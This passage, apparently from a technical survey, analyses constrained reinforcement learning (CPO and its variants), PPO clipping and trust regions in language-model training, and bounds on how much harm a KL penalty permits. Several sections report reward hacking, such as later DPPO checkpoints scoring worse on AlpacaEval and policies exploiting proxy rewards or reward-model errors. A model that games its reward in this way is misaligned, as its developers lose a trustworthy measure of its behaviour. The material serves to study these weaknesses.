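| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.98 | 18 | 22 | 99% |
| Point Push | 5.8 | 9.3 | 27 | 77% |
| Car Push | 4.2 | 6.3 | 34 | 93% |
| Point Goal | 9.3 | 17 | 42 | 86% |
| Car Goal | 13 | 16 | 54 | 82% |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 100% |
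| Swimmer Velocity | 0.016 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 99% |

CPO had the lowest cost of the three on every task, but its reward was negative on five of the seven. Most of its updates on Car Circle left reward unchanged or reduced it, which indicates that it spent much of its time in recovery. With a limit of zero, any observed cost counts as a violation, so recovery can continue indefinitely. Much of CPO's low cost therefore came from policies that had failed to learn the task.

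### Repairs

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, PCPO, avoids the separate recovery step. It takes the best step for reward, ignoring cost, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint. In their four tasks, it had about 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. But its second stage relies on the same linear approximation as CPO, and its advantage hasn't appeared in every test. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues measured a cost of 27.1 for PCPO and 26.9 for CPO.

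Zhang and colleagues removed two sources of error instead. Their method, FOCOPS, first finds the best new policy without regard to what the network can represent. This policy has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp((A − νA_C)/λ)

Here A is an action's advantage for reward and A_C its advantage for cost. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this policy, so it needs neither a Taylor expansion nor the inverse of H. It also excludes from training any sampled state where the KL divergence has grown too large, which is stricter than limiting the average divergence.

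FOCOPS is still subject to sampling error and state shift, and its worst-case bound on violations is the same as CPO's. It also adjusts ν gradually, so it can react late. Zhang and colleagues report that it performs better than CPO on simulated locomotion. But in tests by Belouadah and colleagues, its costs were 30.8 on PointGoal and 31.0 on CarGoal, both higher than CPO's, so removing the Taylor and inversion errors was evidently not enough on these tasks.

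Wagner and colleagues address the tendency to get stuck in recovery. In their example, which is similar to the gate, an agent can earn reward only by entering a second state, where one of two actions is unsafe. The best policy always enters and always acts safely there. CPO never raises the probability of entering, because that would raise the immediate risk. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction (75% in their main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the step can go towards learning to act safely in the second state. On Point Goal, this raised the reward from −1.5 to 2.4, but the share of runs without a violation fell from 86% to 68%.

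Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) also uses a fractional target, but applies it to the violation. When the policy is over the limit, the tangent gives the shortest step back to the limit. Belouadah and colleagues consider it too aggressive to aim for the limit in a single update when gradient estimates are noisy, so they designed CSPO to remove only a fraction of the excess. They used 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for locomotion. CSPO builds this target into its training objective as a penalty that applies only during a violation, alongside an ordinary Lagrangian multiplier.

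Shorter corrections are also more accurate, because the tangent's error grows with the square of the step length. In the one-variable example, the policy at x = 1.5 has a cost of 1.375, which is 1.125 over the limit of 0.25. A full tangent step back towards the limit leaves the cost 0.247 higher than predicted, while a step 0.3 times as long leaves it only 0.022 higher. But the shorter steps take ten updates to bring the cost below 0.3, whereas full steps take two.

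In the benchmark, CSPO's average cost near the end of training was below 25 on all nine tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 training epochs, each a batch of 20,000 time steps, had an average cost over the limit. CSPO had fewer of these violations than PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks, such as 66 against 112 on PointGoal, and returned to the limit sooner on all nine. On PointButton it had more, 104 against 83. On Ant it had about 123, almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian, even though its average cost near the end was 24.5.

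CSPO guarantees a reduction only when the violation exceeds a threshold, which rises as the chosen fraction gets smaller. The CSPO paper also warns that the method's correction depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are rare.

### When correcting later is good enough

Linearisation is practical because it turns a search over thousands of parameters into a calculation with two multipliers. Its errors can also be short-lived, since each new batch provides a new cost estimate and a new tangent. In the one-variable example, full tangent steps reduce the cost from 1.375 to 0.497, then 0.288, then 0.252, if the trust region allows steps that large. In the table for a limit of 25, CPO was no more than about 3 over the limit on six of the seven tasks. Overshoots of that size may be acceptable for costs such as battery use or wear.

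But each correction in that sequence relies on data from a policy that was still over the limit. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues gives the example of a robot's torque limit, where exceeding the limit even once can irreversibly damage the hardware. Lowering the cost in the next update doesn't undo that damage. The same applies to a collision with a person, where the first violation is the harm the constraint was supposed to prevent.

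For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. CPO's average was 65% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with roughly 25% for the two Lagrangian methods. Those methods don't prevent early violations either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards.

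CPO can also correct itself only if the harm appears in the data. When a batch happens to contain no accidents, the estimated cost is zero, so nothing triggers a recovery step.

Violations during simulated training are harmless, but the final policy may still be unsafe. With a cost limit of zero, 18% of CPO's runs on Car Goal still included a violation near the end of training. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods they tested. They recommend additional safeguards when the policy is deployed.

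## Clipping and trust regions in language-model training

CPO calculates each step from second-order information about KL divergence, which is hard for a network with billions of parameters. Developers of language models instead mostly use PPO or GRPO, which need only gradients. These algorithms rely on clipping, a much weaker check than a trust region.

### An answer as a sequence of actions

A language model's answer is a sequence of actions, one for each token. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the answer has a probability of about 0.00004.

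The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, and there is no discounting. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is that answer's reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, tokens in the correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and tokens in the wrong answers have −0.25.

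Training systems often take several gradient steps on each batch of answers. In their stability tests, Qi and colleagues took four steps on 512 answers. At the first step, the policy being trained is in principle identical to the old policy that generated the answers, so every likelihood ratio is 1. By the fourth, it has moved away from the old policy.

### What clipping does

For a token with likelihood ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximises:

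min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. With a typical ε of 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If A is positive and r is above 1.2, the objective is flat, so the token's term no longer pushes its probability up. If A is negative and r is below 0.8, the term no longer pushes it down. In all other cases the gradient is the same as without clipping.

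Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further, but it doesn't limit the ratio. All tokens share the network's parameters, so updates for other tokens can still push the ratio out of the band. Yao and colleagues point out that the clipped token then provides no gradient to bring it back. They describe simple policy optimization, an alternative that replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty. Its objective for each token peaks at the same edge of the band, but its gradient pulls back any ratio that goes past that edge.

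### One token as a measure of the whole distribution

The likelihood ratio is related to total variation by an exact formula:

total variation = ½ × (average of |r − 1|, with tokens drawn from the old policy)

PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token that the old policy generated, which is a single sample from this average. Yang, Shi and colleagues prove in *Stale but Stable* (2026) that if |r − 1| were at most ε for every token in the vocabulary, total variation would be at most ε/2. With ε at 0.2, that would be a real trust region of 0.1. But the ratio of one sampled token doesn't limit the ratios of the others.

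Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Result with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Inside the band |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Clipped |

The first change moves about 19 times as much probability as the second, yet only the second triggers the clip. When the common token falls to 0.80, the combined probability of all other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Their ratios average 20, far outside the band, but the old policy produces one of them only 1% of the time. If the common token begins a refusal and the others begin a harmful answer, the model now starts a harmful answer 20 times as often, but 99% of the samples at that position have a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the band.

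Clipping limits rare tokens more tightly, but only if they appear in the data. A harmful token with a probability of 0.0001 will usually be absent, so PPO has no ratio to clip if other updates raise its probability.

This strictness also slows learning, so developers have a reason to relax it. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often were numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter for reasoning. When they removed the clip for tokens that had a probability below 0.1 under the old policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, learned substantially faster.

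### The error over a long answer

Exact reweighting multiplies all the token ratios in an answer. The surrogate replaces that product, minus 1, with the sum of (r − 1) over the tokens. Qi and colleagues derive the exact error for a reward R and an answer of T tokens:

true change − surrogate = average of R × Σₜ (rₜ − 1) × (rₜ₊₁ · rₜ₊₂ ⋯ r_T − 1)

The average is over answers from the old policy. The surrogate drops the product of all later ratios, and the last factor is that product minus 1. In the gate example, which has two actions, the only costly run has a probability of 0.0001 and a ratio of 50 at each action, so the error is 0.0001 × 49 × 49 = 0.2401, as before. In a long answer, the dropped product can be very large even if every ratio is well inside the clipping band. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000.

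Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error for rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest KL divergence at any token in any context, with the old policy as the first argument. For a sequence of T tokens, the classical bound is T(T − 1)δ, which is 1,677 when T is 4,096 and δ is 10⁻⁴.

Much of this comes from how the classical proof treats the shift in contexts. It adds the largest per-token total variation once for every earlier token, which reaches about 29 by the end of the answer, although total variation can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues instead add up the KL divergences and apply Pinsker's inequality to the total, which gives 0.45. The error bound then grows with T^(3/2) instead of T². They tighten it further by assuming more about how the two policies differ:

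| Formula | Further assumption | Bound at T = 4,096, δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| T(T − 1)δ | None | 1,677 |
| (4/3)T^(3/2)δ | None | 35.0 |
| (8/3)T^(3/2)·a·√(δ/2) | Largest per-token total variation a = 0.005 | 24.7 |
| 2T√(δK) | Total KL over the answer K = 0.01 | 8.2 |
| 4T·a·V | a = 0.005, and total variation between whole answers V = 0.05 | 4.1 |

The assumed total KL is 0.01. If every token were at the maximum, the total would be 0.41, so the average token's KL from the old policy must be about one-fortieth of the maximum.

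Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee non-vacuous, but every value in the table exceeds 1, the largest possible change in reward. Their T^(3/2) bound falls below 1 at this length only if δ is under about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The paper's experiments use a per-token limit of 0.05, about 17,000 times as large. The bounds are more useful for short answers. With 100 tokens and a δ of 10⁻⁴, the T^(3/2) bound is 0.13.

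### An average limit can miss a rare context

All of these formulas use the largest KL divergence at any token, but training systems usually monitor an average. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average guarantees a limit on the maximum. Suppose that one context occurs with probability p, the KL divergence there is 1, and the policies are identical everywhere else. The maximum is then 1, but the average over answers is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

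A KL divergence of 1 in a single context can be a large change in behaviour, such as a fall in the probability of refusing from 0.99 to about 0.35. If that context occurs once in 100,000 answers, the change adds only 0.00001 to the average KL per answer.

An average limit still gives some protection. Qi and colleagues prove that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the error is at most 4 times the expected sum of per-token total variations. In the example, this is less than 0.00003, so the change hardly affects expected cost on the old policy's answers. As with the gate, the danger is that the context could later become common, for example because users send different prompts. The bound also shrinks only in proportion to the distance, and for 4,096 tokens it is below 1 only if total variation averages less than about 0.00006 per token.

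### Distance that no update intended

The relevant distance is between the policy that generated the answers and the policy being trained. In practice, the two can differ even before the first training update.

Most systems generate answers with fast inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as Megatron. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and at different precisions, so their rounding errors differ. The resulting differences in token probabilities are usually tiny.

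These differences can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. In an example from Li and colleagues, a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. If the training software gives 0.9, the ratio is 900. When an answer has a negative advantage, PPO clips only ratios below 0.8, so a rounding difference can give this token 900 times the normal weight in the update.

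In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between the probabilities that the training and inference programs give the same token. In a model without experts, the differences stayed close to zero, consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were extreme, and the extremes grew when the two programs chose different experts in more layers. Reweighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities removes the bias in the next-token probabilities but does not correct the shift in contexts. On their trained mixture-of-experts model, reweighting also made the bound on the gradient's squared error more than 20 times larger than it was without correction.

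A common compromise is to cap the weights. Qi and colleagues found that a fixed cap made training collapse sooner, and suspected that it suppressed too much of the signal from low-probability tokens. Yu and colleagues designed a cap that is looser for these tokens and tighter for those the model is confident about. For each of their three expert models, this cap had the highest average score across five maths benchmarks of the methods they tested.

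Training on old data also increases the distance between the current policy and the one that wrote the answers. Asynchronous systems keep hardware busy by continuing to train while other machines write answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that the trainer moves ahead both while an answer is being written and while it waits to be used. Yang and colleagues compared runs in which the machines writing answers received new parameters every training step or every eight steps. The benchmark score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one step, but with a lag of eight it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that clipping large ratios controls variance but introduces a bias, through which the delay can still affect convergence.

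Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including matching the calculations exactly and using the same 16-bit number format, FP16, throughout. Another is routing replay, introduced in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), which records which experts the inference software used and makes the training software use the same ones. But *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds and isn't a fixed numerical defect. It proposes adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which is an early sign of instability.

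Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should reach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the mismatch grew during training until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Training also collapsed when the clip measured distance from old probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those the inference software had used.

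They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in an answer with a negative advantage. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, so an average over all tokens would give them very little weight.

### Checking probabilities instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence PPO (DPPO), which blocks an update if it moves a token's ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence at that token is above a threshold. Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The simpler one compares only the sampled token's old and new probabilities. The other also compares those of the 20 most likely tokens and the combined probability of the rest. Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence, so both can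 miss a large change.

In the earlier example, the simple approximation gives 0.19 for the common token. The threshold of 0.15 in the stability tests would block any further fall in the token's probability, but the threshold of 0.2 in most of the larger experiments would not. DPPO also allows the rare token's probability to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which PPO would clip. Allowing such increases helps the model learn useful rare words, but if the token begins a harmful answer, this increase makes that harm 100 times as frequent.

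The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems, in five configurations, and tested them on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with better scores in all five. GRPO collapsed in one configuration, and CISPO, which caps the weights but never blocks an update, collapsed in another.

Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a learned reward for open-ended answers. After 150 steps with DPPO, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, had risen from 59% to 81%, compared with 77% for GRPO. DPPO's reward rose from 51 to 70 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. A better trust region makes the surrogate approximate the score in use more accurately, but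 it can't correct errors in that score, and a learned harm score could fail in the same way.

### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues argue that blocking individual tokens isn't enough, because it removes those tokens' gradients but leaves the two policies just as far apart, and later tokens still come from contexts that the new policy may rarely produce. Their method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), stores the inference software's full output, calculates the exact KL divergence at every token, and discards the entire answer if any value exceeds the limit.

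The error bound applies only if the limit holds in every context the model can reach, in which case TRM has nothing to discard. If the limit fails in any context, even a very high acceptance rate doesn't make the bound valid. Li and colleagues recommend treating the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and keeping it above 70%, but even a rate of 100% is weak evidence about rare contexts. A batch of 512 answers has only about a 0.5% chance of including a context that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

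They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the limit to hold everywhere, but the guaranteed improvement shrinks by the rejection rate. A rejection rate of 30% lowers it by 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Long answers are more likely to fail because they have more tokens that can exceed the limit. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding it, 66% of 4,096-token answers pass, but only 19% of 16,384-token answers do.

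In tests with Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems, ordinary PPO clipping made the mismatch worse and lowered scores. Training was stable when Li and colleagues limited either the largest KL divergence in an answer to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. When they doubled these limits, training failed with either one alone but succeeded with both. The limit on the maximum caught outliers, and the limit on the average restricted accumulated drift.

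### Limits that vary within an answer

An early change matters more than a late one because it alters the context of more tokens. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a method called CPPO, which allows a total variation of 0.15 at the first token, or 0.2 for the paper's largest model, and raises the limit by a quarter over the course of the answer.

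CPPO also has a cumulative budget. For one model, the total divergence up to any token, with later tokens weighted slightly less, may not exceed 0.15 plus 0.015 for each earlier token. Two tokens with a divergence of 0.15 each among the first 11 therefore use up the budget, and CPPO then blocks updates that would increase the divergence further until enough tokens with little divergence have followed.

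Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four Qwen3 models. The table gives the best average score, in percent, on three years of AIME problems within a fixed amount of training:

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| TRM, maximum | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
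| TRM, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO scored highest on every model, and its lead was largest on the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which could write answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. TRM with a limit on the maximum was the tested rule closest to the theory, but it scored far below GRPO on the same model. Expert-routing flips and long answers probably caused it to discard too much data.

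The order of CPPO's limits mattered too, since scores fell when Mao and colleagues randomly reassigned the same limits to different positions. But the limits are much too loose to give a useful guarantee. With the settings for the 1.7B model and a reward of at most 1, the paper's formula gives an error bound of about 94,000 for a 4,096-token answer, compared with 755,000 for a uniform limit of 0.15.

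Yang and colleagues adjust the limits according to mismatch rather than position, narrowing the clipping band for the 10% of tokens in each batch with the most extreme ratios. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and routing replay, the method's best AIME 2024 score was 35.8% at a lag of one step and 34.8% at a lag of eight.

### From reward to harm

The experiments on these remedies measure reward, benchmark scores and training stability, but not whether a model stays within a safety constraint. A run can be stable and score well on maths while the model becomes more likely to give harmful answers.

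The same error formula and bounds apply to harm if R is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the share of harmful answers. The required accuracy is much higher, though. An error of 0.5 would be half the scale for a maths reward, but a developer who accepts harm in 1% of answers might tolerate an error of only 0.005. For 4,096-token answers, the T^(3/2) bound guarantees an error that small only if the largest per-token KL divergence is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

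*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as enforcing its limit on harm with PPO and a Lagrangian multiplier. PPO then clips updates based on the combined score for helpfulness and harm, so it does not separately limit changes that increase harm.

Few studies measure the constraint directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) scores individual answers from a test set for both helpfulness and harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with PPO under a harm limit and evaluates the combined objective on a separate batch, but the model has only 70 million parameters. A large enough gain in helpfulness can also improve the combined objective while harm stays above its limit.

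*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that models kept their safety guardrails when trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. This result concerns the safety of the trained models, not the accuracy of a surrogate for harm. To measure that accuracy, researchers would need to vary the size of the update and compare the surrogate's predicted harm rate with the rate in fresh answers from the new policy.

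## How much harm a KL penalty allows

Besides clipping, many language-model developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. Even if the reference is safe, the new policy can be unsafe, because the penalty measures the total change in behaviour and a dangerous change can be a tiny part of that total.

### The policy with the highest penalised reward

With a KL penalty, training maximises:

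average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference)

The new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at zero, the reference model has no influence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-penalized objective to control theory in the 2000s and credits Ziegler and colleagues with first adopting it for language models in 2019.

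If the policy can be any probability distribution, the problem has an exact solution. For each answer y to a given prompt:

best policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line of algebra. For any policy, the penalised reward equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from that policy to the best policy. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same.

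If one answer scores a point higher than another, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A harmful answer with a reference probability of one in a million reaches one in a hundred if it scores 9.2β more than every other answer, which is only 0.92 points when β is 0.1.

The best policy under a KL penalty never reduces a non-zero probability to zero, and a reference model that learned from human text gives some probability to almost any harmful answer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training is close to the best policy, any further cut in the probability of bad outputs must lower the penalised reward. The penalty therefore limits the removal of harmful behaviour as well as its growth.

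### What a small KL divergence permits

Suppose a harmful event has probability μ under the reference model and p under the new policy. A formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) splits the KL divergence into the part due to this change and two further parts that are never negative. The smallest KL divergence at which the event can reach probability p is therefore:

p ln(p/μ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − μ))

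For a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010. The total is 0.082 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, or about 0.00008 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. A policy that writes two answers and keeps the one with the higher score can have a KL divergence of ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats, from the original, which is more than twice the amount that is enough to make the harmful event 10,000 times as common.

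The table assumes that the event starts with a probability of one in a million and that nothing else changes. Raising that probability to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000 but adds little to the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of this ratio, 9.2, and multiplies it by the new probability, 0.01. The chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (likelihood ratio − 1)² under the reference model, is much more sensitive to such changes.

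| New probability | Likelihood ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.000014 | 0.00008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.00036 | 0.0098 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0059 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1.06 | 10,000 |

Capping the likelihood ratio of whole answers at 10 would keep the event's probability to at most one in 100,000, however little the event contributes to the average. A chi-squared limit has to be low to give similar protection, since a limit of 1 still allows the probability to increase a thousandfold.

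Making the event rarer in the reference model helps little under a KL limit. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that at a fixed KL limit, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks only like 1/ln(1/μ), where μ is its probability in the reference model. At a fixed chi-squared limit, that maximum shrinks like √μ. If μ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, a KL divergence of 0.082 still allows the event to reach a probability of about one in 260, while a chi-squared divergence of 100 allows one in 100,000.

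General safety bounds based on KL divergence are looser still. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the new policy's harm rate by the reference's rate plus √(2 × KL). At 0.082 nats, this bound allows a harm rate of 40%, whereas the exact formula limits an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy to 1%. Even with the exact formula, keeping that event to one in 10,000 would require a KL limit of 0.00036 nats, about 1/500 of the KL divergence from choosing the better of two answers.

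Averaging over prompts lowers the penalty further, as it does for rare contexts under a trust region. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 invites a harmful answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times. A policy that always gives that answer to those prompts can have an average KL divergence from the reference of only 0.014 nats.

All these figures are worst cases. Training moves probability towards answers that get higher reward, so the actual harm depends on whether harmful answers get higher reward.

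### Extreme errors in the reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty protects against errors in a learned reward. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

Their conclusion depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the true value of these policies approaches a limit no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

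The proof constructs such policies by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t. Since each of these answers scores at least t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a higher threshold gives the same gain in reward with a lower KL divergence.

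The table shows this for c = 10, first for a heavy-tailed reference, whose probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, and then for a light-tailed one, whose probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

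With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 at every threshold. With the heavy tail, it falls towards zero, while the chi-squared divergence rises.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. In this case, optimising the measured reward also improves the true value, despite the errors.

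The unfavourable theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference model, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow during training, which could still raise the true value. They are more worried about methods that cap the KL divergence or keep it near a target by adjusting β. Once measured reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

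Catastrophic Goodhart is a loss of benefit, and it doesn't necessarily make the average outcome worse than the reference model's. But the same mathematics applies to harm. If accident sizes under the reference model are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily large expected cost at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This can't happen if each run's cost is at most 1, in which case the rare-event formula gives the limit on expected cost.

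### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed.

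Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would give a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The average reward would rise by less than 0.03, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large rise in reward with a small KL divergence.

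These results don't rule out the problem. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The independence assumption is a greater weakness, because Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, whose true value is between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go mostly to mediocre answers, so stronger selection can't raise the average true value much above 1. This kind of dependence could explain why true quality eventually fell under optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

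Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. This divergence has an adjustable order α. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + chi-squared) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α grows. For the rise in probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, these three values are 0.082, 4.6 and 9.2. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the divergence at any order above 1 also limits the gain in measured reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

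They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against a small reward model and judged it with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off. The pattern was similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to find nonsense token sequences that a reward model would overrate.

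The powers made the tails artificially heavy, whereas Zhang and colleagues say common reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also used a β of 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders imposed a penalty at least as strong as the KL penalty. Any extra strength may account for part of the improvement.

### Distance between the states that policies visit

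*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how designers choose a proxy, a measurable substitute for the true reward, that works well for ordinary behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true aim is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when automated cars drive much as people do. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps never get through.

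Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a base policy, which plays the part of the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]

The proxy and true gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound allows a true loss of up to 0.25. The bound describes the worst case, in which the policy exploits the uncorrelated part of the proxy as much as the divergence permits.

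The chi-squared divergence here compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action in it. The usual language-model penalty compares only which actions they choose in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on the distance between two policies' actions can, in general, guarantee a minimum gain in true reward.

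For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing policies by their actions is equivalent to comparing them by the states they visit. The two comparisons can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because a small change in an early action can lead to very different later states. Kwa and colleagues note that comparing state visits doesn't remove the weakness of KL divergence under heavy tails, so the choice of divergence also matters.

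The table shows median true rewards over five seeds, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands. In the language-model task, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
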